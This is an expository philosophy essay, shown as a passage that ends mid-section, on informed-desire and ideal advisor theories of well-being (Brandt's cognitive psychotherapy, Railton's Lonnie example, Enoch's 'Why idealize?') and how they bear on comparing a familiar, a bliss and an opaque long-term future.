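# Ideal Advisor Theories of the Good and the Ranking of Long-Term Futures

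## Defining the good by what we would want if we knew more

Ideal advisor theories are accounts of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. They hold, roughly, that a thing is good for a person when a fully informed version of that person, who makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual person to have it. The American philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton gave the best-known versions in 1979 and 1986. Most of the debate since then has concerned one person choosing among careers, marriages and pastimes. The theories can also be applied to choices that affect the long-term future. People alive now may influence which of several very different futures comes about, and they know almost nothing about what it would be like to live in them.

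### The simple desire theory

Defining the good by what we would want if we knew more is best understood as a repair to an older, simpler desire theory. On that theory, a thing is good for a person if she wants it, and the more she wants it, the more she benefits from getting it. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) explains that the wanted thing only has to happen; the person need not feel satisfied afterwards. The theory is appealing because it is hard to believe that someone benefits from things she does not care about and never will. Philosophers call the underlying requirement internalism about a person's good, meaning that nothing is good for a person unless she could, in suitable conditions, care about it.

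Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks holds water but that actually holds bleach. The simple theory seems to imply that drinking it would be good for him. If we count only what a person wants for its own sake, the theory need no longer imply this, because the man wants the drink only as a means to relieving his thirst. But this fix does not handle Heathwood's example, in which he craves a slice of cherry pie and wants to eat it purely for its own sake, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries.

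Heathwood argues that the simple theory survives even the case of a man who wants to eat a pie that will make him ill. Eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him all things considered, because the illness will keep him from getting many other things he wants, such as going on a hike. This reply seems right as far as it goes, so the fact that people sometimes want things that harm them is not enough reason to reject the simple theory.

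Foods that a person has never tasted pose a further problem for a theory based on actual desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines that he would love pineapple if he tried it but has no desire to eat any now. Eating it would surely benefit him, yet he has no desire for the theory to count. A defender could reply that he will want the pineapple once he tastes it, and that satisfying this desire is the benefit. That may be right, but the same reasoning implies that a drug benefits people if it creates a craving and then satisfies it, and few people would think such a drug improved their lives.

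In the pineapple case, Sobel lacks acquaintance with pineapple. Similarly, another of his characters is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know what the marriage would be like. The two are incompatible, and it would fail. The usual repair is the informed desire theory, which holds that what is good for a person is what the person would want if he or she knew, and vividly appreciated, all the non-evaluative facts. Non-evaluative facts include how pineapple tastes and what a marriage would be like day to day. If the theory also included facts about what is good, it would assume what it is meant to explain. The person must appreciate the facts vividly because someone can know a fact and be unmoved by it, like the man who drinks champagne knowing that it will disagree with him.

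In a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that someone who wants to see a film does well to look up when it starts, while a fully informed version of the same person already knows the time and has no wish to look it up. Copying the wants of the informed self therefore gives the wrong result. The standard answer, which Railton gave, is to treat the informed self as an ideal advisor and ask what it would want for the actual, ignorant person. Theories that copy the informed self's wants and theories that use it as an advisor are both full-information theories, since in both a person's good is determined by what the person would want with full information. The changes in knowledge and reasoning that turn the actual person into the hypothetical one are called idealization.

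### From Mill to Harsanyi

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that each man calls good whatever he desires. Sobel traces the move from actual to informed desire to John Stuart Mill, two centuries later. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with pleasure. Mill instead proposed a test, by which the better of two things is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both, leaving moral considerations aside. Mill's competent judges are real people who have tried both things, whereas in later theories the judge is the person whose good is at issue, with knowledge that the person may never actually have.

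In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick held that what a man wants at a given moment is only his apparent good, because it may disappoint him once he has it. His example is a man who drinks champagne, having foreseen its bad effects without having "fore-felt" them. Sidgwick therefore looked to what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the thing would be like.

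Sidgwick then noticed that some ways of living change what a man is disposed to want, a difficulty that matters a good deal for long-term questions. A man may sink into the life of a contented pig and die without regretting it, though he might have been something better, so the absence of later regret cannot prove that he chose well. Sidgwick therefore placed the imagined choice in the present, before the change. On this account, a man's future good on the whole is what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick found this account intelligible but did not adopt it. He thought it closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's own good has authority and so carries a dictate of reason, which a forecast of one's desires does not supply.

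John Rawls applied the formula to whole plans of life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he says that the best plan for a person is the one he would adopt with full information, and that this plan determines his real good. Rawls calls this plan "objectively rational" and distinguishes it from the "subjectively rational" plan, which is the best someone can do with the information he has. A person who follows the subjectively rational plan may end up badly off, but has nothing to reproach himself for. People today who try to choose well for the distant future can hardly hope for more than subjective rationality. Rawls also concedes that very little about the content of a good life follows from the definition alone.

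The economist John Harsanyi applied the idea to the theory of social welfare. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he describes a man called Ron, who has pneumonia and prefers medicine B because he falsely believes it works. If Ron were informed, he would prefer medicine A, and Harsanyi holds that welfare economics and ethics should count that preference. The ultimate standard is still Ron's own preferences, corrected for his factual errors. But Harsanyi also set aside "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands all day, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. More facts would not obviously remove either of these, so Harsanyi's idealization already does more than correct a person's beliefs.

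### Whose good, and what the wants do

All of these accounts concern what is good for a person, which is narrower than the value of a future. Suppose a biologist sacrifices her health and most of her friendships to spend her whole career on a vaccine against a disease that breaks out only after her death. Her life might well have gone better for her if she had become a lawyer, but history went better because she worked on the vaccine. When we judge the value of a future, we are likewise judging how good a whole course of events is, considering everything and everyone in it.

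Sidgwick defined both a person's own good and good overall in terms of hypothetical desire. "Ultimate good on the whole for me" means what I should desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I considered only my own existence. Without "for me", it means what I should desire, as a rational being, if I had an equal concern for all existence. The definitions differ only in their range of concern, so the step from one person's good to the value of a future depends on equal concern. Sidgwick adds this concern as a separate assumption, because full information does not guarantee it. A person may know everything about the lives of strangers and care about them no more than before.

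It also matters whether wants ground value, meaning that things are good because someone wants them, or track it, meaning that wants only indicate a goodness that is there anyway. Welfare economics shifted from the second view to the first. In 1920, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He proposed to measure these states with money, but only indirectly, through people's desires and aversions. As Heathwood tells the story, later welfare economists dropped the states of mind and held that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. They could still use the same market data.

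The view that informed desires track what is good for us and the view that they ground it disagree about strange desires. Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Suppose he still wants to do this with every fact vividly before him. If informed desires track what is good, his desire seems mistaken. If they ground it, his desire can't be mistaken, and counting grass is what is good for him. Heathwood finds it hard to see why information must always remove a desire of this kind. He adds that some suspect that people who expect this are unconsciously assuming that idealization removes desires for things not worth having. Subjectivism, as Sobel defines it, is committed to the grounding view, which Brandt and Railton also hold.

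An ideal advisor is easy to confuse with the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. An ideal advisor is a better-informed version of a particular person. If two sisters inherit one house, each sister's advisor may quite properly want that sister to have it. The ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how things are for everyone concerned, and has no stake in the outcome, and its reaction settles what division of the house is right. In the terms of *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022), Firth's theory is dispositional because it makes moral truth depend on how an observer would react, and absolute because the observer is the same whoever is asking. Ideal advisors differ from person to person, and nothing in the definition guarantees that they agree.

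### Why the theory appeals to people who think about the long-term future

People who think about the very long run tend to suspect that some present values are mistaken. Earlier generations took slavery for granted, and it would be surprising if the present one had no comparable errors to discover. On many questions about the future, most people have no settled view. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-run future, mentions the questions of how many people there should be and whether it would be acceptable to design minds that willingly serve others and enjoy it.

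Many people who think the present generation could be mistaken about values also doubt that values exist apart from anyone's attitudes. These two views are in tension. On the simple desire theory, people can be wrong only about how to get what they want or about which of their wants will interfere with others, so no one can fundamentally want the wrong things. Those who believe in independent values can allow for that kind of mistake, but they have to explain what such values are and how anyone finds out about them.

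Informed-desire theories appear to allow that people can be deeply mistaken about their own good without positing values independent of desire. What people want now may be very far from what they would want if they knew the facts. The truth they are missing is about themselves, like the undiscovered liking for pineapple in Sobel's example. Sidgwick wrote of his own version that the notion of good has an ideal element, but that this element can be stated wholly in terms of actual and hypothetical fact, without a fundamentally separate judgement of value. This is a strong attraction for anyone who hopes to fit ethics into a scientific picture of the world. It is easy to believe that there is a fact about whether someone would like pineapple, but the theory also requires a fact about what a person would want in conditions that no human being has ever been in.

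### Three futures

For the next few decades it may not matter much which theory of the good is correct. Forethought observes that people with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and autonomy, and attributes this partly to these goods being useful for almost any purpose. If so, the agreement should weaken as people come to have plenty of these goods and turn to what they want for its own sake. Three imagined futures, each stable and very long-lasting, illustrate the differences.

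In the *familiar future*, people much like those alive today live long, healthy and free lives. They have ended disease and poverty, but they still fall in love, quarrel, raise children, play music and sometimes regret their choices. Nobody needs special enlightenment to see why this would be good, and it is probably close to what most people picture when asked to describe a better world.

The inhabitants of the *bliss future* are minds that earlier generations engineered for intense, uniform pleasure, and they have few other wants. Forethought suggests that a life ever better optimised for pleasure may come to resemble "some kind of undifferentiated state of bliss", with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. The inhabitants have no complaints and never will, so asking them settles little, for the reason Sidgwick gave when he wrote about the contented pig. But a person who finds the prospect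 bleak has never felt anything close to that pleasure, and may be like someone who turns down pineapple without having tasted it.

The *opaque future* is the work of vastly enhanced minds, perhaps the remote descendants of people who changed themselves step by step. Forethought expects that with advanced technology some people might stay basically human while others turn themselves into "post-humans", or move their minds onto computers and modify them into any of a million forms. The minds in the opaque future have remade their world in pursuit of goods that present people have no concepts for. It contains no friendship, pleasure or knowledge that a visitor from today would recognise. Its makers regard it as a very great achievement, but the visitor would see a lot of activity and could not say whether any of it was worth doing.

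Which of these three futures informed versions of present people would prefer is a question about hypothetical psychology, and someone could in principle answer it without settling anything about value. Whether their preference would make that future better than the others is a separate question. The answer depends on whether informed preferences ground value at all, and on whether preferences that determine what is good for one person can also determine how good a whole history is, when most of those who live in it are someone else.

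## Brandt's and Railton's definitions

Brandt and Railton agree that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want with better information, but they disagree about how much better the information must be. Brandt's informed person knows roughly what the scientists of her own time could tell her, while Railton's knows everything. They also disagree about whether the informed person's wants concern her own life or the life of her less informed counterpart. These differences matter little to someone choosing between two drinks, but they matter a good deal to someone comparing the familiar future with the bliss future, because nobody has discovered most of the facts that bear on that comparison.

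### Brandt's test for desires

Brandt set out his account in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he also built a theory of moral rightness on it. He proposed replacing the word "good" with "rationally desired", because he thought "good" too inflexible for the questions that people most need to ask about their desires. He did not claim that the new phrase reports what people mean by "good". As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt claimed that people can use it to make any identifiable point about the good in sentences that contain no value words. Sennett distrusts the word "identifiable", since Brandt could dismiss as unidentifiable any point that the new phrase fails to capture. But the proposal is attractive because psychologists could in principle find out whether someone would go on wanting a thing after taking in the facts, without first agreeing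 about what is worth wanting.

On this account, as Murphy (1999) quotes it, a state of affairs belongs to a person's welfare only if "that person would want it if he were fully rational". Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive or result from a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process a person confronts the desire with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". A desire that could not withstand the process is irrational, whether or not the person ever goes through it. Brandt eventually favoured happiness over desire as the thing to promote, but his test for desires does not depend on that choice.

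Brandt's term "cognitive psychotherapy" is misleading, because the process involves no therapist and need not treat any illness. Brandt had noticed that many kinds of psychotherapy work partly by getting patients to attend to facts, and he kept only that part. The person has to reflect without the influence of anyone's prestige, without evaluative language, without rewards or punishments, and without artificially induced states such as relaxation. Brandt excluded these because any of them could introduce somebody's values. For example, a patient who stops wanting to gamble because she admires her therapist has adopted the therapist's attitude and may have learned nothing about gambling.

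Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires, meaning those that would persist even if the person ignored the thing's probable consequences. Desires for a means are easy to correct. A man who learns that his bus leaves at five, not six, will want to be at the stop earlier. It is much less obvious that facts can change what someone desires for its own sake, and many philosophers have thought that two people with different ultimate ends could go on disagreeing however much they both knew. Brandt thought that facts sometimes do change intrinsic desires, and that psychologists had begun to find out how.

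The information has to be both available and relevant. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt counted as available the propositions accepted by the science of the person's own day, factual propositions supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. So the person who undergoes cognitive psychotherapy doesn't know things that no one has found out. Available information is relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants, which makes relevance a purely causal notion. The height of a mountain is relevant to a climber's wish to climb it if dwelling on the height would strengthen or weaken the wish. Brandt does not ask whether the height *ought* to make a difference, since that question would bring back the evaluative words he was trying to replace.

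### How the process is supposed to work

Brandt uses the psychology of conditioning to explain how going over the same facts repeatedly could change a person's likes and dislikes. People acquire many of these by association. If a neutral thing often comes together with something pleasant, they come to like the neutral thing, and the liking spreads to whatever resembles it. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways these associations can weaken on Brandt's view. In counterconditioning, an unpleasant experience takes the place of the pleasant one. In inhibition, the pleasant experience stops occurring, and eventually the neutral thing no longer attracts the person. In discrimination, the person reminds herself of the differences between the thing she first learned to like and other things that are merely similar. Piper takes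 discrimination to matter most for Brandt's argument, presumably because a person can do it just by thinking.

One of Piper's examples is a fear of dogs. Suppose a large dog bit a girl when she was five, and as an adult she dislikes being near any dog. Her aversion is intrinsic, because she feels it at the sight of a spaniel asleep behind a fence, without thinking of a bite. Telling her that spaniels seldom bite changes nothing, because she already knows that. To put the aversion through cognitive psychotherapy, she has to call up what she knows while she feels the aversion, for instance when the neighbour's spaniel trots up the path. She pictures the dog that bit her, a guard dog she had startled at its food, and notices how the spaniel differs from it. She recalls the hundreds of dogs she has passed unharmed. She repeats this over the following days.

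If she acquired the aversion by generalizing from one untypical dog, it should weaken as she learns to distinguish that dog from others and as no pain follows. The aversion would then be irrational, and living with a dog may be good for her. But if it stayed just as strong after she had repeatedly brought everything relevant to mind in an ideally vivid way, it would count as rational, and avoiding dogs would to that extent be good for her.

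Brandt describes four sources of mistaken desire, one of which is generalizing from an untypical example. Another is false belief. Piper imagines someone who wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks it will give his parents the assurance they want about his finances, and who then discovers that they care more about his happiness. A third source is advertising and cultural prejudice, which can produce desires and aversions toward things people have never experienced. Someone may, for example, look down on a low-prestige job that he would find satisfying. The fourth is severe deprivation early in life, which can leave a person with an exaggerated drive. Childhood poverty may produce a need to pile up money, and childhood neglect a need for recognition. Brandt expects such drives to weaken when the person sees clearly where they came from and how much has changed since.

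### Objections to cognitive psychotherapy

Piper doubts that these desires would weaken. A rich man who reflects on his poor childhood may want wealth all the more, because the memory gives him a reason to congratulate himself. Or the desire may be so deeply rooted in his character that nothing could remove it.

Brandt wrote that people learn certain likes and dislikes so firmly at an early age that these may survive any amount of reflection, and he accepted that on his definition they are rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. His examples are a compulsive eater who knows exactly what he is doing to himself, and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after he has lost his family, his job and his friends. A defender of Brandt could reply that these people cannot really have appreciated the facts, but the only evidence for that would be their failure to change. A better reply is that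 the alcoholic presumably also wants his family back, and that desire survives reflection too, so drinking may be bad for him on balance even though the craving for it is rational. This works as long as he wants his family back more than he wants to drink, which may not be true in a bad case of addiction.

Sennett suggests that Brandt could have used three categories. Desires that the process weakens would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it leaves alone would be non-rational. The alcoholic's craving would then no longer count as rational, but neither would many harmless likings that no information would affect, such as a fondness for the colour green. If only rational desires bear on a person's good, these likings would not count towards it. So Brandt had some reason to count every desire that is not irrational as rational. Sennett is right, though,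 that Brandt gives no argument for this default, which matters for the long-term future.

In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper argues more generally that undoing childhood associations differs from deliberating, and that Brandt has given a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Brandt could perhaps accept this description. He was offering a replacement for an old word, and he could say that it matters little what we call the new property as long as we have reason to care about it. But Velleman's objection casts doubt on whether we do.

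Velleman points out that facts affect desires only through some representation of them, and people can represent the same facts in very different ways. For example, a man who wonders whether he wants to keep eating meat could study a table of figures about slaughterhouses, watch a film shot inside one, or read a livestock farmer's memoirs. Even if all three conveyed the same facts, the table might leave him indifferent, the film might revolt him, and the memoirs might give him a new respect for the trade. If so, there is no single answer to what he would want after vividly representing the facts.

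The most vivid representation should not automatically decide, because vividness can distort. A medical student who repeatedly and vividly pictures every operation that could go wrong may lose her wish to become a surgeon, and few of us would think she had found out what was good for her. Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" suggests a standard for how vivid a representation should be, but it is hard to state that standard without judging which reactions the facts deserve, and he meant to avoid judgements of that kind. Having the person go through every representation in turn does not help either, since the order may affect the result.

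A more promising reply is to narrow the theory's scope. Brandt could say that a desire is rational only if it would survive whichever representation the person used, and irrational only if it would survive none of them. Many desires would still clearly pass or fail. A desire to drink from the glass of bleach, for example, would fail however the person represented what bleach does to the throat. Desires that would survive only some representations would be neither rational nor irrational, so the theory would provide only a partial ranking of the lives open to a person. Brandt wanted more than this, but an incomplete theory could still be true.

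Don Loeb (1995) thinks the difficulty goes deeper. He argues that people find full-information theories attractive because of what he calls the epistemic intuition, roughly the thought that a person's desires improve when the person becomes better informed. If the result of cognitive psychotherapy depends on how someone happens to present the facts, it is not clear that the changes in desire are improvements. Loeb traces the problem to a causal approach he finds in all theories of this kind, which concern the desires that information would cause rather than the desires it would support.

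The blog post *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010) illustrates the gap between the two with an imagined brain implant. If the person with the implant learned new facts about plant biology, the implant would rewire their brain and produce a brute desire to eat grass. In Brandt's causal sense, these facts are relevant to the person's diet, because learning them would change what the person wants to eat. Yet they give the person no reason to eat grass now.

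A defender would want to exclude implants and require that information work in the normal way, for example by discrimination. That seems to give the right result about the woman and the spaniel. But losing her aversion seems to be an improvement because she had drawn a conclusion about all dogs from one bad-tempered one. If that is what discredits the aversion, then its disappearance under reflection is only evidence of the fault, and a good theory would have to describe the fault itself. Brandt could answer that disappearance under reflection is the best indicator available to someone who wants to avoid evaluative assumptions. That position is defensible, but it is much more modest than the claim that "rationally desired" can fully replace "good".

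### Railton and the dehydrated traveller

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts from a comparison between wanting and tasting, and does not rely on conditioning or repetition. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the person's constitution and the surroundings, and a thing attracts a person because of the same kinds of facts. Railton calls the facts behind a want its reduction basis. They are the kind of facts scientists study, which suits his larger aim of finding a place for value, and later for moral rightness, in the natural world.

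To correct for ignorance and confusion, Railton takes an actual individual, A, and imagines an improved version, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's physical and psychological constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, and about the laws of nature that govern them. He makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. The definition concerns what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition. Railton gave a shorter version in *Facts and Values*, another 1986 article, which Shemmer (2011) quotes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. In this version, a person's good is whatever he would want himself to want or seek if he looked at his own position while "fully and vividly informed" about it and about himself, and reasoned without error.

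Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, can see that Lonnie is not only homesick but also dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset Lonnie's stomach further and worsen the dehydration, while plenty of clear fluid would soon make him feel better and even help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear liquids, but after weighing this against the effects of continued dehydration, he would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. On Railton's definition, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie and milk is not, regardless of what Lonnie thinks.

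Lonnie's case is fairly easy because he already wants to get well, and his informed self mostly corrects his view about how to do it. Heathwood's defence of the simple desire theory could also handle the case, since drinking the milk would frustrate Lonnie's desire to recover. Cases are harder for the ideal advisor theory when the informed self would want the actual person to have different ultimate aims, and comparisons between the familiar, bliss and opaque futures are mostly of this kind.

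Railton also uses the example to support his view that facts about a person's good are real, meaning that they hold independently of what anyone believes and make a difference to what happens. He introduces a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, so we explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Lonnie's wants may change too. The milk makes him feel worse. If he later drinks 7-Up and feels better, he may want it the next time he is unwell, and when he can't find it he may settle for a lime soda or the fizzy mineral water he used to scorn. After several trips he may come to want clear drinks when he travels and to dislike milk, having learned something about his own good by trial and error without knowing anything about dehydration.

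Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the reduction basis, the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances that Lonnie-Plus would draw on, and not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. He compares Lonnie-Plus to a fully informed physicist who is one-fifth confident that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. Her confidence doesn't explain why the probability is one fifth; the physical facts explain both. So on Railton's view the advisor's wants are, strictly speaking, a sign of what is good for a person. But the view still belongs with those on which wants ground value, because the facts about Lonnie count towards his good only as facts that would lead an informed Lonnie to want one thing and not another.

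The theory sets no limit on what those wants might be. Railton allows that some people may be made in such a way that unappetizing things are essential to their flourishing. He would rather criticize such things as morally bad or aesthetically worthless than deny that they could be good for anyone. Rawls's example of the man who counts blades of grass would therefore not be a problem for his theory. He also would not have to deny that intense, uniform pleasure is good for minds that earlier generations built to want nothing else.

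### The conditional fallacy

Railton's definition adds a layer to Brandt's, in that what counts is what the informed person would want the actual person to want. The added layer deals with the problem of the film-goer that crazy88 and a co-author describe, whose informed counterpart has no wish to look up the time. This problem is an instance of what the philosopher Robert Shope (1978) named the conditional fallacy. People commit it when they define what something is like now by what it would be like in other conditions, and overlook that those conditions would change it. For example, a dark room can't be defined as one that a person who went in with a lamp would find dark, because the lamp would light up the room. Shope found the mistake in the work of several philosophers who wrote about knowledge, in Rawls's definition of "good", and in some versions of the ideal observer theory.

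The film-goer's case is not quite enough to refute Brandt, because she wants to look up the time only as a means to seeing the film, and Brandt tests what people want for its own sake. But some people want to find things out for the sake of knowing them. A woman who loves detective novels enjoys not knowing who the murderer is. A version of her who knew the ending of every novel could not look forward to that pleasure, and might well not want to read another. It doesn't follow that detective novels are bad for the woman herself. Similarly, in Railton's own example, A+ wants no more information for himself because he already has it all, but he may want A, who lacks it, to want more.

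The fallacy is a smaller problem for Brandt's theory than for one that gives the informed person complete knowledge and then defines the actual person's good by her wants. Someone with only the available information still has plenty to discover, but she no longer wants to learn what she already knows. The advisor form avoids this problem because the informed self considers the actual person's situation, including that person's ignorance.

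Railton concedes that A+ may not be able to set aside his own present desires when he considers what he would want in A's place. He treats this as a problem of measurement. Just as an instrument can disturb what it measures, giving a person vast knowledge may disturb the interests we hoped to infer from his reactions. Railton thinks this calls for caution and a theory of such disturbances, but not for scepticism about whether people have interests.

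Shemmer objects to the advice itself, because the informed self has to adjust his own wants to fit the actual person and the definition contains no standard for doing so. Shemmer compares the case of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. This desire is evidence of John's own aims, but not of what would be good for the neighbour. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart, we should suspect him of a perverse wish to see the other suffer. We could stipulate that the informed self is benevolent, but being benevolent towards someone means aiming at that person's well-being, which is what we were trying to define.

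Railton's theory makes perversity less likely, because A+ considers what he would want to want if he were in A's position, and most of us do not want to suffer in positions we might come to occupy. But it does not supply the missing standard. In Shemmer's example, an informed self converts to a religion, which the information permits but does not require. It is unclear whether he should want his unconverted counterpart to convert too. Shemmer considers four readings of the theory and finds only one adequate. On that reading, the informed self can want the actual person to have only those desires that he could justify to that person, or to someone whom that person has good reason to trust. Shemmer argues that this conflicts with ordinary intuitions about what is good for people. It would also seem to rule out advice in favour of the opaque future, since its makers pursue goods that nobody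 alive has the concepts to understand.

Loeb objects that Railton's theory accommodates the epistemic intuition only by idealizing so heavily that it loses its connection with the person whose good is at issue. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present this as a conflict between the principle that how well a person's life goes depends to a large degree on what that person desires and the principle that it depends to a large degree on how well the person understands the facts. The more weight a theory gives to complete understanding, the less its verdicts reflect the desires of actual people.

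Railton does say how the informed self's verdicts connect with actual motives. People usually wonder whether something they want is really good for them because they suspect that they know too little or have been swayed by a few striking features. Learning that their fully informed selves would want them to want it would ease that worry, and learning the opposite would add to it. Railton admits that this connection is "merely psychological" and not logically required. It seems to hold for Lonnie, who would probably put down the milk if he found out what Lonnie-Plus thinks. It is less clear whether a person would care in the same way about the verdict of an informed self whose tastes and aims had become very unlike her own.

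### How much the two informed people know about the far future

Connie Rosati (1995) groups Brandt and Railton with Sidgwick and Rawls under the label "Ideal Advisor". The label fits Railton better, since Brandt's informed person does not advise anyone. Murphy points out the differences shown in the table.

| | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|
| Information admitted | What the science of the person's day accepts, what public evidence supports, and logic | Everything about the person and his circumstances, including the laws of nature |
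| Whose desires count | The person's own, as they would be after cognitive psychotherapy | Those of a fully informed version of the person, who considers the actual person's situation |
| Which wants decide | First-order wants: what the person would want | Second-order wants: what the informed self would want the actual self to want |

Suppose we apply Brandt's test to the desires of someone considering the three futures. She can learn a lot about the familiar future, because doctors, historians and social scientists have gathered plenty of evidence about what it is like to live in good health and relative freedom, and she can call that evidence vividly to mind. She can learn much less about the bliss future. Neuroscientists know something about pleasure, and people have described falling in love or taking heroin, but nobody has any evidence about what a life of engineered and unbroken pleasure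 would be like for the mind that lived it. There is no available information about what happens in the opaque future.

Suppose the thought of the bliss future horrifies her. Her horror may well come from novels and films, since she has never met a mind of this kind, and Brandt would regard that origin as suspect. But she needs facts to dislodge the aversion, and hardly any are available, so it remains. Because Brandt counts every desire that is not irrational as rational, her aversion is rational. A man enchanted by the same future would keep his enchantment, and it would be rational too. Where people know very little, cognitive psychotherapy tends to approve whatever attitudes they started with.

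The result also depends on the date. Someone told in 1780 that surgeons would one day cut open thousands of people's chests every week would probably have been appalled. Reflecting on the science of her time would not have changed her mind, because doctors did not yet use anaesthetics. On Brandt's definition, her aversion to such a world was rational. But it would be strange to conclude that a world with heart surgery was worse for her than one without it, when all she lacked was a fact that nobody had yet discovered.

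Brandt could reply that people can use his test, whereas nobody can consult a person who knows everything. This is a reasonable defence of the test as a guide to what we should want given our present ignorance, much like the plan that Rawls calls subjectively rational, but it does not make the test plausible as an account of what is good for us. We would not expect whether the bliss future would be wonderful or empty to depend on what evidence anyone had in 2026.

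Railton's theory gives the intuitive answer here. A+ has no gaps in his knowledge, so a person's horror at the bliss future, or indifference to the opaque one, may simply be a mistake. But the people who have to choose may have no way of finding out. Lonnie does not need Lonnie-Plus, because any competent pharmacist would tell him the same thing, or he could learn it from his own bad stomach over several trips. Nobody can learn about the three futures this way. Whichever came about would last, leaving no second attempt, and the inhabitants of the bliss future would have no disappointment to learn from.

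It is also less certain that there is a fact for A+ to know. Railton himself asks whether the description of A+ is definite enough to fix what he would want. One of his suggestions is that we can get to A+ by small steps. We are fairly confident how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned one thing about milk, and a long enough series of such changes might take us to full information. Railton notes that this depends on a "big 'if'", namely that the order of the steps makes no difference in the end. Few people would doubt this in Lonnie's case. But getting from a present person to someone who vividly understands the lives of vastly enhanced minds would take a great many steps that no one has ever taken, and we have no experience from which to judge whether a different order would lead to the same desires.

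## Why idealize at all? Enoch's challenge and the replies

Brandt and Railton both deny that a person's actual wants can settle what is good for her. *On the limits of idealized values* lists many ways a theorist might improve those wants: giving her all the relevant information, having her imagine the facts vividly, removing her biases and any attitudes she does not endorse, or adding any amount of intelligence, willpower or empathy. Each change would probably alter some of her wants, so a theorist has to explain why they chose one over another. In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) raised a more basic difficulty. He argued that people who think wants make things good have no reason to change the wants at all.

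### The watch that makes the time

Enoch's argument applies to every account on which facts about value consist in facts about how people would respond under ideal conditions, including accounts of morality and of reasons for action, but it is easiest to follow in the case of a person's good. Enoch begins with someone who tells the time by his watch. He can make this method more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. These improvements make sense because the time does not depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong.

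Now suppose that the watch's reading determined what time it is. Then, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". Similarly, a chess club might have a rule that play ends when the club's clock shows ten. A weak battery would make the evening longer, but the clock could not be wrong about when play ends. Members who changed the battery to make the clock more accurate about the end of play would be confused.

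If a person's informed wants track what is good for her, then giving her information makes her wants a more reliable guide to it. Subjectivists, however, hold that her wants make things good for her. *On the limits of idealized values* defines something as valuable for her if, and because, she would value it after idealization. On this definition, there is no prior fact about value for her wants to track, so idealization cannot be justified as a way to make them more reliable.

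So far this rules out only one reason for idealizing. Enoch also thinks that people who tie a person's good to wants already have a reason to use actual wants, so anyone who uses other wants owes a special explanation. Railton, for example, was drawn to his theory by the thought that what is good for a person must suit or engage that person, and Bernard Williams held that a person's reasons must be able to explain what the person does. Enoch says that both thoughts concern people as they are, not their better-informed counterparts. He suspects that theorists turned to informed wants only because actual wants gave the wrong answers.

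Enoch also claims that no special explanation will work, and he argues for this by going through the ones he finds in the literature. If he is right on both counts, subjectivists face a dilemma. They can count actual wants, which fits their motives but seems to give hopeless verdicts about cases like the bleach. Or they can count informed wants, which gives better verdicts, but the only good reason for doing so presupposes that wants do not ground value. Heathwood would deny that the simple theory's verdicts are hopeless, but most defenders of ideal advisors accept that they are bad.

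### The explanations Enoch considers

Enoch calls the reason for charging the watch the natural answer to the question of why we should idealize. Another possible answer is that informed wants give the right verdicts. He grants for the sake of argument that they do, but says that a theory needs something else in its favour, because many theories could agree with our judgements about cases. If a philosopher starts with actual wants, notices that people sometimes want to drink a glass of bleach, and adds information until the bad verdicts go away, the added information looks ad hoc.

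Sobel doubts that this explains why so many philosophers were drawn to informed wants. Critics of full-information theories often complain that nobody can know much about what a highly idealized person would want. Someone rigging a theory to produce the answers he already believed would surely choose an idealization whose results were easier to check. This is a good reply to the charge of deliberate rigging, but it is less effective against the suspicion that people unconsciously assume information will remove desires for worthless things. Harsanyi's decision to set aside "spurious" preferences, which information might not remove, does look ad hoc.

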